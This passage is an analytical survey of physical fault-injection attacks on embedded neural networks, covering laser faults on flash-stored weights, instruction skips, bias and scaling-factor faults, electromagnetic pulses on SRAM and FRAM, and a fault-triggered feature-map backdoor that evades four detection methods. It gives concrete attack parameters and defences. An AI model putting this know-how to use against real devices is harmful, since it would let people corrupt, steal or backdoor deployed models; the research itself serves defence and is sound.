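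Heating took nearly 17 minutes at each position, where the team fired 1,000 pulses of 0.9 seconds, one per second. The team filled the flash with zeros to make every fault visible and found that the pulses changed an average of 2.2 bits per position. A third of the positions with faults had exactly one. When several bits changed, they were always in neighbouring cells. The results held on four chips, although the number of pulses needed varied somewhat between them.

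The team demonstrated the attack on AES, a standard encryption method that relies on a fixed table of 256 bytes. A few series of pulses changed one entry of the table from C0 to C2 in hexadecimal, flipping a single bit. The faulty table made certain values disappear from the encrypted output, which let the team work out the secret key from 3,000 encrypted messages.

No published experiment appears to have made such a lasting change to a neural network's weights. There is no physical reason why the attack should fail, because the chip packs the bytes of the AES table into 32-bit words exactly as it would pack INT8 weights. A group of neighbouring faults would set the same bit in weights four places apart. Changing ten well-chosen sign bits cut the accuracy of Dumont's digit network to 25%, and the same ten changes stored in flash should have the same effect at every inference. Making them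 would take several hours, at 17 minutes or more for each position, and some would also cause unintended faults nearby.

With such a change, the attacker would not have to time the laser to the program. Laser sensors on the chip would also miss it, because they need power to work, as Grandamme, Bossuet and Dutertre (2024) point out in *Laser Fault Injection on power off devices*. A checksum over the stored weights could detect the change at the next start, but it would miss a fault that affects only the copy on its way to the processor.

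### What an attacker would need

These attacks require physical access to the chip, with its package removed. Breier and Hou (2022), in *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?*, consider opening the chip the main drawback of lasers. The attacker has to remove the package mechanically or with chemicals, sometimes has to thin the silicon, and may destroy the fine wires that connect the chip.

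Breier and Hou estimate that a complete laser bench costs up to about $100,000 and an electromagnetic one about $30,000. Kelly and Mayes built a working laser set-up in 2020 for under $500. But Dumont's results came from a professional bench with two independent laser spots and timing control of a few nanoseconds, and it is unknown whether the cheaper laser could reproduce them.

These demands matter less to an attacker who wants to steal a network than to one who wants a camera or a lock to fail in use. To steal a network, the attacker can buy the product, open it and spend weeks on it, and it does not matter if the device never works again. Reading weights is therefore the more plausible use of the laser, at least for small networks. To make a device fail in use, the attacker would have to bring the laser bench to the device, or alter its flash in a laboratory, close it up and put it back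 unnoticed. Nobody has yet shown the second route with a neural network.

Timing is another obstacle to attacking a running chip. Dumont and Hector both relied on a signal they had added to the program, and a commercial product would not provide one. Hector and colleagues suggest that an attacker could find the right moment from the chip's power consumption or radio emissions, but they leave this to future work.

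The networks were also tiny. Dumont and colleagues argue that network size is not the main limit, because the Bit-Flip Attack works on networks with millions of weights. Their argument is strong for attacks that only ruin accuracy, since those may need only a few faults. However, the 13 flips that defeated ResNet-18 in simulation could be anywhere in the network and in either direction, whereas the laser is more restricted. The argument does not apply to reading weights, because the attacker has to test every weight and the time grows with their number.

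The team sees the chip as the limit. An attacker has to work out how its flash is organised, and experiments on weights have hardly moved beyond one simple design. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) reviews earlier work and lists laser faults on stored weights only for the Cortex-M3, at 7.4 or 8 MHz. Dumont's chip was made with a 90-nanometre process, which is old and coarse by current standards. Its clock cycle lasted 125 nanoseconds, and the laser pulse lasted 200. On a chip running at 100 MHz, the same pulse would span 20 cycles and could also corrupt the instructions between the loads. Even the shortest pulse from Grandamme's bench, 50 nanoseconds, would span five cycles.

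Newer or more expensive chips may also encrypt their flash, scramble the order of its contents or add error-correcting codes. Grandamme and colleagues accept that these measures would stop their attack on a switched-off chip. They chose a microcontroller without these protections because it is typical of cheap connected devices, whose makers often leave them out to save money.

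## Faults that hit the program and leave the weights intact

Dumont and colleagues fired their laser while the processor was loading a weight. Between those loads, the processor reads its instructions, which on a microcontroller are usually stored in the same flash memory as the weights. A pulse can also corrupt an instruction, and the network may then give a wrong answer even though every weight is correct.

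An instruction is a number, usually 16 or 32 bits long, whose bits select an operation and the registers it works on. If a pulse changes some of those bits on their way to the processor, the processor carries out a different operation. Sometimes the new operation has no effect on the calculation, and this fault is called an instruction skip because the result is the same as if the program had left out a step.

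A changed instruction can also do something unwanted. Moro and colleagues pulsed a chip while it ran instructions that do nothing, and afterwards found that a register's contents had been written to memory. Only one single-instruction replacement could explain this: BF00, the do-nothing instruction, had become 6000, which stores a register to memory. That change turns several 1s into 0s, which the team never saw when it pulsed data loads on the same chip.

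### Telling a program fault from a wrong weight

The timing of a pulse can help show whether it hit a load instruction or the value being loaded, because the chip fetches the instruction first. In *Experimental evaluation of two software countermeasures against fault attacks*, Moro's team moved a pulse across a 200-nanosecond interval around a single load. The wrong results fell into two groups about 100 nanoseconds apart. Earlier pulses hit the instruction, and most made it invalid, so the chip raised an error. Later pulses hit the value and produced a much wider variety of wrong numbers.

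In a longer program, the two kinds of fault can look identical. Moro's team also pulsed a chip while it ran a program that added eight numbers, each a different power of two. Every wrong total was short by exactly one of those numbers. Either a skipped addition or a number read as zero would produce that result.

To settle such cases, the team stopped the chip after the pulse and read its registers through a debugging port. It then simulated the program with every possible instruction in place of the targeted one. If no replacement gave the observed registers, the team concluded that the pulse had changed data. This was the case for FFF45679, a value the chip often returned instead of 12345678. A match is weaker evidence that the pulse changed the instruction, because corrupted data could give the same registers.

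The value in a single register is sometimes enough to tell whether a fault skipped a load or corrupted the loaded data. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, a register held the hexadecimal value 36 from one pixel when the processor loaded the next pixel, 49. A skipped load would have left 36 in place, but the register contained 00 after the pulse, so the load had taken place and the value was wrong. With a laser on flash, which can only turn 0s into 1s, an experimenter could also store weights made up entirely of 1s, so that any remaining error would have to come from something other than changed weights.

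Most of these tests require access to the chip's registers, which closed products rarely allow. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) notes that earlier work on this commercial accelerator did not establish where on the device the faults arise or whether they persist after the disturbed inference.

### A laser on the activation functions

Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *DeepLaser*, describe their experiment as the first physical fault attack on a neural network. They aimed at activation functions, which convert a neuron's sum x into its output. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. Two older ones squeeze the sum into a fixed range, from 0 to 1 for the sigmoid and from −1 to 1 for the hyperbolic tangent:

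$$\text{sigmoid}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad \tanh(x) = \frac{2}{1+e^{-2x}} - 1$$

The researchers targeted an ATmega328P, the 8-bit microcontroller on the Arduino UNO hobby board, running at 16 MHz. They opened the package and aimed a near-infrared laser at the back of the chip. The chip was three millimetres wide, but only a region of about 50 by 70 micrometres responded to the laser. It ran a small random network with 19 inputs, 12 hidden neurons and 10 outputs.

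Some of the activation functions took more than 2,000 instructions. The team moved the laser pulse through the whole function, one fault per execution, to eventually hit every instruction. When the network's answer changed, they looked up which instruction the chip had been running when the pulse hit.

| Function | What the chip skipped | Output instead of the correct y |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | the jump past the lines that set the output to zero | 0 |
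| Sigmoid | the minus sign in the exponent | 1 − y |
| Hyperbolic tangent | the minus sign in the exponent | −y |

For a sum of 2, the sigmoid should give 0.88, but without the minus sign it gives 0.12. With ReLU, the program stored the correct output, but because the jump was missing, it ran on into the next lines and erased that output. The researchers also tried softmax, which turns the last layer's sums into probabilities. The chip returned either nothing or invalid values, and they could not work out why.

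Breier and colleagues used simulation to estimate the effect on a useful network. They trained larger networks on MNIST digits, to a test accuracy of about 97% to 98%, and applied the same faults to random neurons in the last hidden layer. The networks misclassified more than half of the inputs only when faults hit at least half of that layer's neurons with sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent activations, or three-quarters with ReLU. ReLU probably tolerates more faults because many of its neurons output zero anyway.

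The laser caused only one fault at a time, so the experiment supports the claim that an instruction skip can silence or invert a single neuron. The simulation assumed that someone could do this to dozens of neurons during one inference, which the experiment did not show.

### One skipped instruction in an image classifier

A single skip can do much more damage at a step that many neurons depend on. Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, using electromagnetic pulses and a laser on a 32-bit Cortex-M4 microcontroller. Their network sorted small greyscale pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST into ten categories. It had 70,914 weights and other trained values, stored as 8-bit integers.

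On a computer, the original network was right 91% of the time. On the chip, accuracy ranged from 77% to 88% across random sets of 100 pictures, because some calculations overflowed the integer format. The team ran all its physical tests with the set that gave 77%.

To find spots where a pulse caused skips, the researchers ran a program that repeatedly subtracted 1 from a register. A final value that was too high meant the chip had skipped a subtraction. Electromagnetic pulses caused skips only within a 200 by 100 micrometre area on a chip four millimetres wide, and the laser caused them at different spots. As in the experiments on weights, the researchers added a signal to the program to time the pulses.

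The first target was a convolutional layer, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, an array of numbers that shows where a certain pattern occurs. The program runs the layer's 32 filters in a loop, and a branch instruction at the end of each pass sends the processor back for the next filter. If the chip skips that branch, the loop ends and the remaining filters never run.

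Leaving the loop at the 17th filter had little effect in simulation, where accuracy stayed between 75% and 82% on five sets of pictures. Leaving it sooner did more harm. The team suggests that the earlier filters capture most of the useful features. Real electromagnetic pulses gave nearly the same curve as the simulation, apart from a few pulses that missed and two filter positions where the board crashed. The researchers found it hard to time the laser to different filters, so they tried it only on the first one, and accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing.

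In these early exits, the chip repeated the answer from the last inference that had run correctly, rather than guessing, because the old feature maps were still in its working memory. This fits the 10% accuracy, since with ten categories an earlier picture belongs to the same category as the current one about a tenth of the time. Gaine and colleagues point out that a device that checks identities might admit a stranger straight after an authorised person. The stored weights would be intact afterwards, and the next inference would overwrite the evidence. Clearing the memory between inferences prevents the effect.

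The team's next target was a bias, a constant that a neuron adds to its sum. Training sets the biases along with the weights. By disturbing the instruction that stores a bias for the calculation, the researchers made the program use a memory address in its place, which is a far larger number. They did this for each of the 24 neurons in one layer, with similar results, and published the accuracy for four:

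| Cause of the faulty bias | Neuron 0 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38% | 26% | 40% | 28% |
| Laser | 37% | 26% | 41% | 28% |
| Electromagnetic pulse | 40% | 37% | 56% | 35% |

One neuron's oversized output presumably outweighs the others in the next layer. With a fault in neuron 0, the network labelled about half of the pictures as T-shirts, whatever they showed. An attacker could therefore push the network toward a certain answer by choosing which neuron to disrupt. In simulation, resetting any neuron output beyond ±2,048 restored normal accuracy.

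Accuracy fell less when the fault skipped the step in ReLU that sets negative sums to zero. It fell to 74% with the laser, as the simulation had predicted, but to 61% with electromagnetic pulses. The pulses also set some positive outputs to zero, which happened in neither the simulation nor the laser test. The table shows the same pattern, with laser results within one percentage point of the simulation while electromagnetic results differ by up to 16 points.

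These results depend on how the software library arranges its loops. When the team simulated a skip in a different library's convolution code, the network classified 98 of 100 pictures as T-shirts.

A checksum over the weights would not detect any of these faults. Moro's team used electromagnetic pulses to test a general protection that repeats instructions so that losing one copy does no harm. It failed when the copies were 16 bits long, because the chip fetches 32 bits at once and a single pulse could corrupt both copies. With 32-bit copies, very few faults got through. But Gaine and colleagues warn that adding such redundancy throughout a network's long loops could make the network too slow to be practical.

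### A fault that triggers a hidden behaviour

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that a network shows only in response to a trigger, usually a pattern in the input. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* shows that a fault in one intermediate value can be the trigger instead. The researchers tampered with small image classifiers before installing them on a Cortex-M4. The networks worked normally until a fault changed a single value in a feature map, without changing any weights, and then they gave an answer the researchers had chosen in advance.

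The backdoor worked whenever the fault produced the intended value. Electromagnetic pulses produced that value in 13% to 20% of attempts on networks that classify digits and in about 6% of attempts on a network that classifies colour photographs. Short disturbances of the supply voltage succeeded almost every time. The same fault did not change the accuracy of ordinary networks, so the danger depends on someone having altered the model beforehand.

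The team tried four established methods for detecting backdoors. On the digit networks, all four flagged a backdoor triggered by a pixel, but only one flagged a backdoor triggered in the second convolutional layer. On the photograph networks, three flagged the pixel backdoor and none flagged the other. Most of these methods look for a trigger in the input, and the backdoor in the convolutional layer has no trigger there.

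The attacker would need access to the model before it was installed and an identical chip to practise on. The researchers also added timing signals to the program and studied only faults that change one known value. Running the vulnerable step twice in randomised form and comparing the results stopped the attack in 500 single-pulse attempts. For a convolution's core multiplication, that protection would replace one instruction with ten.

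### Whether weights are the most sensitive part

Besides weights, a stored model contains instructions, settings and the names of its parts. In *One Flip Away from Chaos*, Gongye and Fei (2024) compared the effects of bit flips in these components on the DPU, a commercial neural-network accelerator that AMD-Xilinx supplies for its FPGAs. They flipped the bits by editing the file of a small digit classifier, not with a laser or pulse. They flipped each of the file's roughly 47,000 bits in turn and ran every altered version on a real board with 10,000 test images. A second computer restarted the board whenever it froze.

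The intact network was 93% accurate. About 64% of the bit flips had no effect on accuracy and 15% had a minor one. Another 4.5% reduced accuracy by more than a fifth, 8.7% made the program fail, and 8.1% froze the whole system. Roughly one bit in five could therefore cause a serious failure by itself, and hardly any of those bits stored weights.

| Part of the file | Size in bytes | Bits whose flip causes a serious failure |
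|---|---|---|
| Weights and biases | 568 | 0.33% |
| Instructions for the three layers | 1,672 | 22% to 35% |
| Configuration | 1,024 | 13% |
| Names of layers and file sections | 1,344 | 8% to 26% |
| Symbol table | 432 | 16% |
| End of the file | 764 | 39% |

The 0.33% amounts to about 15 bits. There, the harmful flips that Gongye and Fei describe were in the top two bits of the output neurons' biases, and the worst one reduced accuracy to 46%.

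Flipping some of the instruction bits did more damage without stopping the program. After a layer multiplies and adds its 8-bit numbers, the sums no longer fit into 8 bits, so the accelerator divides them by a scaling factor. Gongye and Fei compared the files of many networks and found that the DPU stores these factors in its instructions. Flipping the top bit of a factor of 134 turns it into 6, which makes the results about 22 times too large and pushes most of them to the limits of the 8-bit range. A wrong scaling factor disturbs all of a convolutional layer's feature maps, not just the one that a wrong weight would disturb.

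This weakness also appeared in larger networks. In a separate simulation on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, the researchers flipped the top bit of each layer's scaling factor in ResNet-18. More than half of these flips reduced the network's accuracy from 72% to the level of guessing. In the deeper ResNet-50, 35% of the flips reduced accuracy to that level. The digit classifier was more fragile in TorchScript, a file format for running networks on ordinary processors, than in the DPU version. About 40% of the flips in the TorchScript version caused a serious failure, nearly always because the program would not run.

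Per bit, weights are clearly not the most sensitive part of these files. But the percentages describe files that the researchers damaged before loading them, and a physical fault could occur later. The names, for instance, may matter only while the program starts, so a bit flip after that would probably be harmless. A program that fails is also easier to notice than one that keeps giving wrong answers.

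The harm a random fault does also depends on how much of the file the weights fill. They fill only a tenth of this tiny file, but ResNet-18 has 93 million bits of weights and only a few scaling factors. A stray particle would almost certainly hit a weight in ResNet-18 and probably do little harm. An attacker who could choose the bit would do better to aim at a scaling factor.

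## One electromagnetic pulse on a memory chip full of weights

A magnetic coil several millimetres wide can corrupt a large part of a memory chip at once, but it cannot target one scaling factor or one sign bit. If the chip holds weights, a single electromagnetic pulse changes hundreds of thousands of them. In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier and colleagues compared number formats by storing the weights of four image classifiers as FP32, FP16, INT8 and INT4 and measuring how many photographs each network still recognised after one pulse.

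Three of the classifiers, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, have between 12 and 26 million weights. The fourth, VGG-11, is an older design with about 133 million. All four sort ImageNet photographs into a thousand categories, and before the pulses they were right 67% to 76% of the time in every format.

### From the memory chip to a graphics card

The target was a 4 MB SRAM chip on a board for practicing electromagnetic attacks. According to the board's documentation, ChipWhisperer's *CW521 Ballistic Gel*, a microcontroller fills the SRAM with data, waits for the pulse, and then reads everything back so that a computer can look for errors.

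Breier's team replaced the printhead of a hobby 3D printer with the pulse generator so that the printer could position the coil. They filled the memory with random bytes and fired pulses at 800 positions about half a millimetre apart. At the best position, a pulse corrupted about 15% of the bytes. They then settled on a single pulse of 300 volts lasting 160 nanoseconds, with the coil a millimetre above the chip.

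None of the four networks fits into 4 MB, even with 4-bit weights, so the researchers cut the weights into 4 MB chunks. In each trial they wrote one chunk to the chip, fired one pulse, read the chunk back and put it into an otherwise intact copy of the network. That copy classified 4,096 photographs on an ordinary graphics card that had not been exposed to the pulse.

The team tested 352 corrupted networks, the same as the number of chunks that the four networks take up across the four formats, so each chunk apparently received one pulse. VGG-11 accounts for 239 of the 352 because of its size, and only 73 used integer weights. Without repeated trials of the same chunk, it is impossible to tell how much accuracy would vary from one pulse to the next.

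Because the networks ran on a separate machine, any loss of accuracy must come from the changed weights. In a working product, the same pulse could also corrupt instructions or intermediate results, or crash the device before it produced any output. The experiment therefore measures only how well a network tolerates damaged weights. As a next step, Breier and colleagues propose testing a microcontroller that runs the network itself.

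### What the pulse left in the memory

In every format, a pulse corrupted between about 6% and 7.5% of the bits, or 2 to 2.5 million of the chip's 33.6 million. By comparison, 13 well-chosen flips ruined ResNet-18 in simulation. The share of wrong bits should not depend on the format, since the same cells hold the bits whatever they represent. Because the share was similar across formats, Breier and colleagues could attribute differences in accuracy to the formats and not to the amount of damage.

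The errors recurred at regular intervals along the memory's addresses, most of them in the first 2 MB. The same pattern appeared after the team had switched the chip off and on, and again on other days. The researchers suspect that the pattern comes from either the way the memory controller accesses the data or the limited reach of the coil. They can't tell which from their map, because neighbouring addresses are not necessarily next to each other on the silicon.

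Breier and colleagues show a short stretch of FP32 weights before and after a pulse. The pulse replaced about half of the bytes shown, in blocks. Runs of the byte FE (hexadecimal for 11111110) alternate with runs of the pair 00 3C and with intact weights, in a pattern that repeats every 64 bytes. The byte FF was also common elsewhere in the corrupted data.

This is different from flipping isolated bits. If a fixed byte overwrites unrelated data, about half of its eight bits should match the old ones by chance. With 15% of the bytes overwritten, around 7.5% of the bits should be wrong, which is close to what the team measured.

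The same four bytes mean very different things in the four formats. The values below follow from the definitions of the formats, with the bytes in the order in which the printed weights are stored:

| Bytes in memory | As FP32 | As FP16 | As INT8 | As INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FE FE FE FE | −1.7 × 10³⁸ | NaN twice | −2 four times | −1 and −2, four times each |
| FF FF FF FF | NaN | NaN twice | −1 four times | −1 eight times |
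| 00 3C 00 3C | 0.0078 | 1 twice | 0, 60, 0, 60 | 0 four times, 3 and −4 twice each |

The team tested only this kind of chip, and there is no reason to expect the bytes FE and 3C from another kind. The chip has no error-correcting code, but the common kind of code repairs only one wrong bit per word and could not have repaired whole runs of wrong bytes.

### How a few NaNs take over a network

After a pulse, an average of 1.27% of the FP32 weights in a chunk were NaN, or about 13,000 of roughly a million. The team found no infinite weights, which is unsurprising because infinity requires every fraction bit to be zero. Many of the other corrupted weights were enormous. In one chunk of ResNet-18, the weights ranged from −1.04 to 0.76 before the pulse and from about −3.4 × 10³⁸ to 3.3 × 10³⁸ after it.

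A NaN does more harm than a wrong number. An ordinary corrupted weight has no effect when its input is zero, but in floating-point arithmetic zero times NaN is NaN. A neuron with one NaN weight therefore gives NaN for every photograph.

A convolutional filter uses the same weights across the whole picture, so one NaN weight fills an entire feature map with NaNs. Each filter in the next layer adds up contributions from all the feature maps, and every one of its sums becomes NaN too. From then on the whole network computes nothing else. ResNets have shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, which might seem to offer a way around the damage, but a sum that includes NaN is NaN. At the end all thousand categories have the same meaningless score, and the software's choice no longer depends on the photograph. (Some versions of ReLU turn NaN into zero, which would stop the spread at that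 point.)

All the floating-point ResNets fell to about chance accuracy, whichever chunk the pulse had hit. With a thousand categories, chance is 0.1%, or about four of the 4,096 photographs.

In VGG-11, corrupting 1% of the neurons in one layer can turn all the later results into NaN. The largest layer, FC6, has 4,096 neurons with 25,088 weights each, and holds about three-quarters of the network's weights. In FP32, one 4 MB chunk covers only about 42 of these neurons. At the average rate, each would have more than 300 NaN weights, which would make its output NaN, and that output goes to every neuron in the next layer. When the pulse hit the middle of the FP32 network, where FC6 lies, accuracy fell from 68% to 0.05%, or two photographs classified correctly.

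The huge weights probably contributed less than you would expect from their size. The inputs to FC6 have passed through ReLU and are never negative, so a weight of −1.7 × 10³⁸ makes the neuron's sum hugely negative, and the next ReLU sets it to zero. Huge positive weights produce large values that do reach later layers, because ReLU leaves positive sums unchanged.

FP16 networks collapsed almost as consistently, although only 0.10% of their weights were NaN. That is still about 2,000 per chunk, and one can be enough. The lower share is puzzling because FP16 has a shorter exponent, which should make NaNs more common. A number is NaN only if all its exponent bits are 1 and its fraction is not zero, and FP16's five exponent bits are more likely to be all 1 than FP32's eight. With random bits, about one FP16 number in 32 would be NaN, against one FP32 number in 256. Breier and colleagues nevertheless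 attribute the lower share to the shorter exponent. The bytes FE FE also form a NaN in FP16, so if the pulse had produced them as often in the FP16 chunks as in the printed FP32 sample, the team would have found far more than 0.10%. The corrupted bytes must have differed between the formats in some way, even though the number of wrong bits did not.

### Why integer weights can survive

An INT8 weight cannot become NaN or 10³⁸, because the stored integer always lies between −128 and 127. Breier and colleagues give this limited range as the main reason integer networks kept more of their accuracy.

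Their explanation also mistakes integer values near zero for extreme ones. They call FE and FF "maximal-value bytes" and point out that integer chunks contained a larger share of them than floating-point chunks did, yet lost less accuracy. This makes the integer networks look as if they had survived the worst possible corruption. But the paper gives the INT8 range as −128 to 127 in two's complement, where the top bit counts as −128, so FF is −128 + 127 = −1 and FE is −2. The extreme values are 7F (127) and 80 (−128).

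With a scale factor of 0.01, a weight that becomes FE has a real value of −0.02, so the pulse has nearly deleted it. Networks tolerate the loss of many weights, and engineers routinely remove some to save memory, which is called pruning. Weights that the pulse never changed may also explain the larger share of FE and FF in integer chunks, because trained weights cluster around zero, and −2 (FE) and −1 (FF) are among the most common values in an INT8 network.

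The integer networks therefore benefited both from their limited range and from the particular bytes this chip produced. The benefit from the bytes could disappear on other hardware. Dumont's laser, for example, moved each weight by 128 steps, and ten such changes were enough to ruin an INT8 digit classifier. Overwriting 15% of the INT8 bytes with random values in software would be a simple control. If accuracy fell much further than it did after the pulse, most of the protection would have come from the near-zero bytes.

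Some of the corrupted integers were fairly large. The byte 3C is 60 in INT8, which is almost half the maximum and farther from zero than most trained weights. If the pulse also wrote runs of 00 3C into the integer chunks, about half the bytes in those runs became 60.

INT4 offers less protection than INT8. Its range of −8 to 7 must cover the same real weights, so each step is about 18 times as large. A corrupted weight of −2 in INT4 has about the same real value as −36 in INT8. A 4 MB chunk also holds twice as many INT4 weights as INT8 weights, so a single pulse damages more of the network. Number format also matters in neutron beams, though a particle upsets far fewer bits at a time than this pulse did.

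### Early layers and late layers

The results also depend on which part of the network the chunk came from. Breier and colleagues published accuracies for the first, middle and last chunks of the networks whose accuracy did not collapse in every chunk, and for VGG-11 in FP32. The last chunk holds the weights left over after the full 4 MB chunks, so its size, shown in the right-hand column, follows from the number of weights in the network.

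| Network and format | Before | First part hit | Middle hit | Last part hit | Size of last chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, INT8 | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.37% | 3.1 MB |
| ResNet-34, INT8 | 72.6% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.05% | 0.8 MB |
| ResNet-50, INT8 | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% | 0.4 MB |
| ResNet-50, INT4 | 74.7% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.19% | 0.2 MB |
| VGG-11, FP32 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% | 2.8 MB |
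| VGG-11, FP16 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% | 1.4 MB |
| VGG-11, INT8 | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% | 2.7 MB |
| VGG-11, INT4 | 68.2% | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% | 3.4 MB |

The paper's abstract reports that the accuracy of VGG-11 with INT8 weights stays at around 70%, but this is true only when the pulse hits the middle of the network. In the ResNets, INT8 weights helped little unless the pulse hit the last chunk. A pulse on the first chunk destroyed the accuracy of every network in every format. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 with INT4 weights are missing from the table because they did badly wherever the pulse hit.

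Breier and colleagues conclude that early layers are more sensitive than late ones. This makes sense because the first layers detect simple features such as edges, and every later layer depends on their output, whereas a weight in the last layer affects the score of only one category.

The experiment does not isolate this effect, though, because the last chunks were often much smaller than the first. The two INT8 ResNets that were still right about half the time had last chunks of 0.8 and 0.4 MB, while ResNet-18, which fell to 6% accuracy, had one of 3.1 MB. In ResNet-50, the last 0.4 MB holds the final layer's weights for only about 190 of the thousand categories, assuming that the file keeps each category's weights together, so the other roughly 810 categories would have kept all their weights.

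The position of the weights on the chip matters too. The first layers were at the start of the first chunk, so they were always in the first 2 MB, where the pulse did most of its damage. Writing them to the other half of the chip would have shown how much of their sensitivity was due to their place in the network.

Comparing formats by their last chunks has a similar problem. In VGG-11, the last chunk contains about 2.8 million weights in INT8 and 7 million in INT4, so the gap between 54% and 20% reflects more than the number format. The FP32 and FP16 versions can be compared directly because their last chunks hold about 743,000 weights each. FP32 fell to 0.12%, while FP16 kept 63%. Both chunks lie entirely in the final layer, where a NaN can spoil only one category's score. In FP32, a single category with a huge positive score would be enough to make the network choose that category for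 every photograph. It is less clear why FP16 did better, but its corrupted weights can't exceed 65,504, and fewer of them were NaN.

The middle of VGG-11 with INT8 weights is the most striking case of survival, at 68.14% against 68.19% before the pulse. The difference is two photographs. Breier and colleagues explain it by the size of FC6, which takes up about 98 MB in INT8. One pulse reaches 4 MB of it and corrupts about 15% of those bytes:

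$$\frac{4\ \text{MB}}{98\ \text{MB}} \times 0.15 \approx 0.006$$

The pulse therefore changes about 630,000 of the layer's 103 million weights, or 0.6%. If each neuron's weights are stored together, as the layer's shape in the paper suggests, the changed weights belong to only about 167 of the 4,096 neurons, which is how many fit in 4 MB. The other 96% still work normally and give the next layer plenty of good inputs.

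In FP32, the same layer takes up four times as much memory, so a pulse changes only about 0.15% of its weights, but the network still collapsed. This is the study's best evidence for the effect of number format, because corrupting a smaller share of the same layer did far more damage when the weights could become NaN.

The calculation also weakens the comparison between early and late layers, which would be fair only if the pulse corrupted the same share of each layer. The first chunk of VGG-11 in INT8 contains the first five convolutional layers and most of the sixth. A pulse on that chunk corrupts 15% of the weights in those layers, and probably more in the earliest ones, while a pulse on FC6 corrupts 0.6% of its weights.

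A network on a small device is unlikely to be as resilient as VGG-11. The researchers chose a 4 MB memory partly because small devices have similar memory, but VGG-11 needs about 127 MB even in INT8. A network that fits into 4 MB has all its layers on the chip at once, so every pulse would hit the early ones. It would also have fewer spare weights. Breier and colleagues report that Guillemé and her co-workers found in simulation that pruning makes networks more sensitive to bit flips, presumably because it leaves less redundancy.

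### Weights in ferroelectric memory

Goswami, Chetry and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment closer to an attack on a device in use. They targeted hardware for small neural networks that stores its weights in ferroelectric memory (FRAM), which keeps its contents without power, as flash does, but writes faster and with less energy. They fired electromagnetic pulses while the device was loading the weights. The networks, versions of MobileNet, ResNet and EfficientNet with INT8 weights, sorted small colour photographs into ten categories.

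According to Breier and colleagues' summary of the results, the pulses reduced the accuracy of lightweight networks by up to 40%, while larger networks fared better, presumably because of their redundancy. The abstract of a related doctoral thesis, *Investigation of Security Vulnerabilities in Emerging Compute Architectures*, gives the same figure and adds that the effect occurred only at specific regions of the chip. Using INT8 weights was not enough to protect these networks. A 40% drop is much smaller than the near-total collapse of the INT8 ResNets on the SRAM chip, but the networks, photographs and pulses all differed between the experiments, so the comparison does not show that FRAM is safer.

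A pulse during loading could damage only the copy on its way to the processor, or the original in the FRAM as well. The original can be damaged because of how FRAM works, which *Be Write Back* (Huber and Schink, 2025) explains in detail. An FRAM cell stores a bit in a crystal that an electric field can polarise in one of two directions. Most commercial chips use two crystals per bit, polarised in opposite directions. To read the bit, the chip applies a field that forces both into the same direction. The crystal that has to switch releases a small charge, and an amplifier detects which one it was.

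Reading the cell erases the bit, because it leaves both crystals pointing the same way. The chip has to switch one of them back before it closes the cell. If a disturbance delays or prevents this step, the cell stays in an undefined state, and the next read returns a value that depends mostly on tiny manufacturing differences in the amplifier. DRAM also has to restore a bit after reading it, but restarting a device clears its DRAM and loads fresh data, while FRAM keeps the error when the power goes off.

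Huber and Schink tested this on a microcontroller with FRAM, using the same model of pulse generator as Breier's team and also a 4 mm coil. They fired pulses while the chip was reading its memory, then checked for lasting changes. Of 100 coil positions, 15 produced a change at least once, and six of those did so on every attempt. This fits the thesis's finding that only certain regions are vulnerable. The memory's error correction did not prevent the changes.

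To hit one particular read, the pulse had to fall within a window of about 30 nanoseconds. Damaging a network without targeting specific weights would be easier, because loading the model reads every weight and each read exposes some of them to this fault, so a badly timed pulse could still hit other weights. In a separate test on stand-alone FRAM chips, Huber and Schink disturbed the supply voltage instead and found that one read could affect a whole row, which on some chips was 64 bits, enough to hold eight INT8 weights.

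The thesis also reports that reads and writes on FRAM chips can be told apart by their radio emissions, which might help an attacker recognise when a device starts loading its model. It describes a statistical attack that extracts weights from such emissions and could copy some small networks with as little as 0.5% of their training data. This attack measures emissions without changing anything in the device.

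### Comparing memory types

These experiments used different chips, coils and methods, so they cannot show which kind of memory is most sensitive. Liu and colleagues tried to find out by testing all their chips with one set-up. Pulses caused errors in their two DRAM chips roughly four to ten times as often as in their flash and SRAM chips, and caused none in the EEPROM.

The way the researchers counted errors limits what the ranking means. They moved a 1.4 mm probe across each chip in 1 mm steps and fired up to 100 pulses at each position, varying the length and timing. As soon as a pulse caused an error, they moved on to the next position. The error rate is total errors divided by total pulses, so it includes all the positions and settings that never worked. It therefore reflects how easily someone searching the chip will find a fault much more than how reliably a pulse works at a good position.

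Differences in method help to explain why SRAM looks robust in Liu's study and fragile in the one by Breier and colleagues. In Liu's scan, about one pulse in 2,000 caused an error in the SRAM chip. Breier and colleagues found the best position and setting before they tested any weights, and a single pulse then corrupted 15% of the bytes. They also used a wider coil and a different SRAM chip.

Liu's team fired the pulse while a processor was reading the memory, whereas Breier's SRAM was holding data between a write and a read. This difference in timing could affect some memory types more than others. A DRAM cell is especially vulnerable during a read because reading erases its contents, which doesn't happen in SRAM.

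The EEPROM chip's error rate of zero is weaker evidence of resistance to pulses than it appears. The chip held only four kilobits and probably came in a small package with room for a few dozen probe positions, so the scan would have used a few thousand pulses at most. At the SRAM chip's error rate, that many pulses would produce only one or two errors on average, and could easily produce none.

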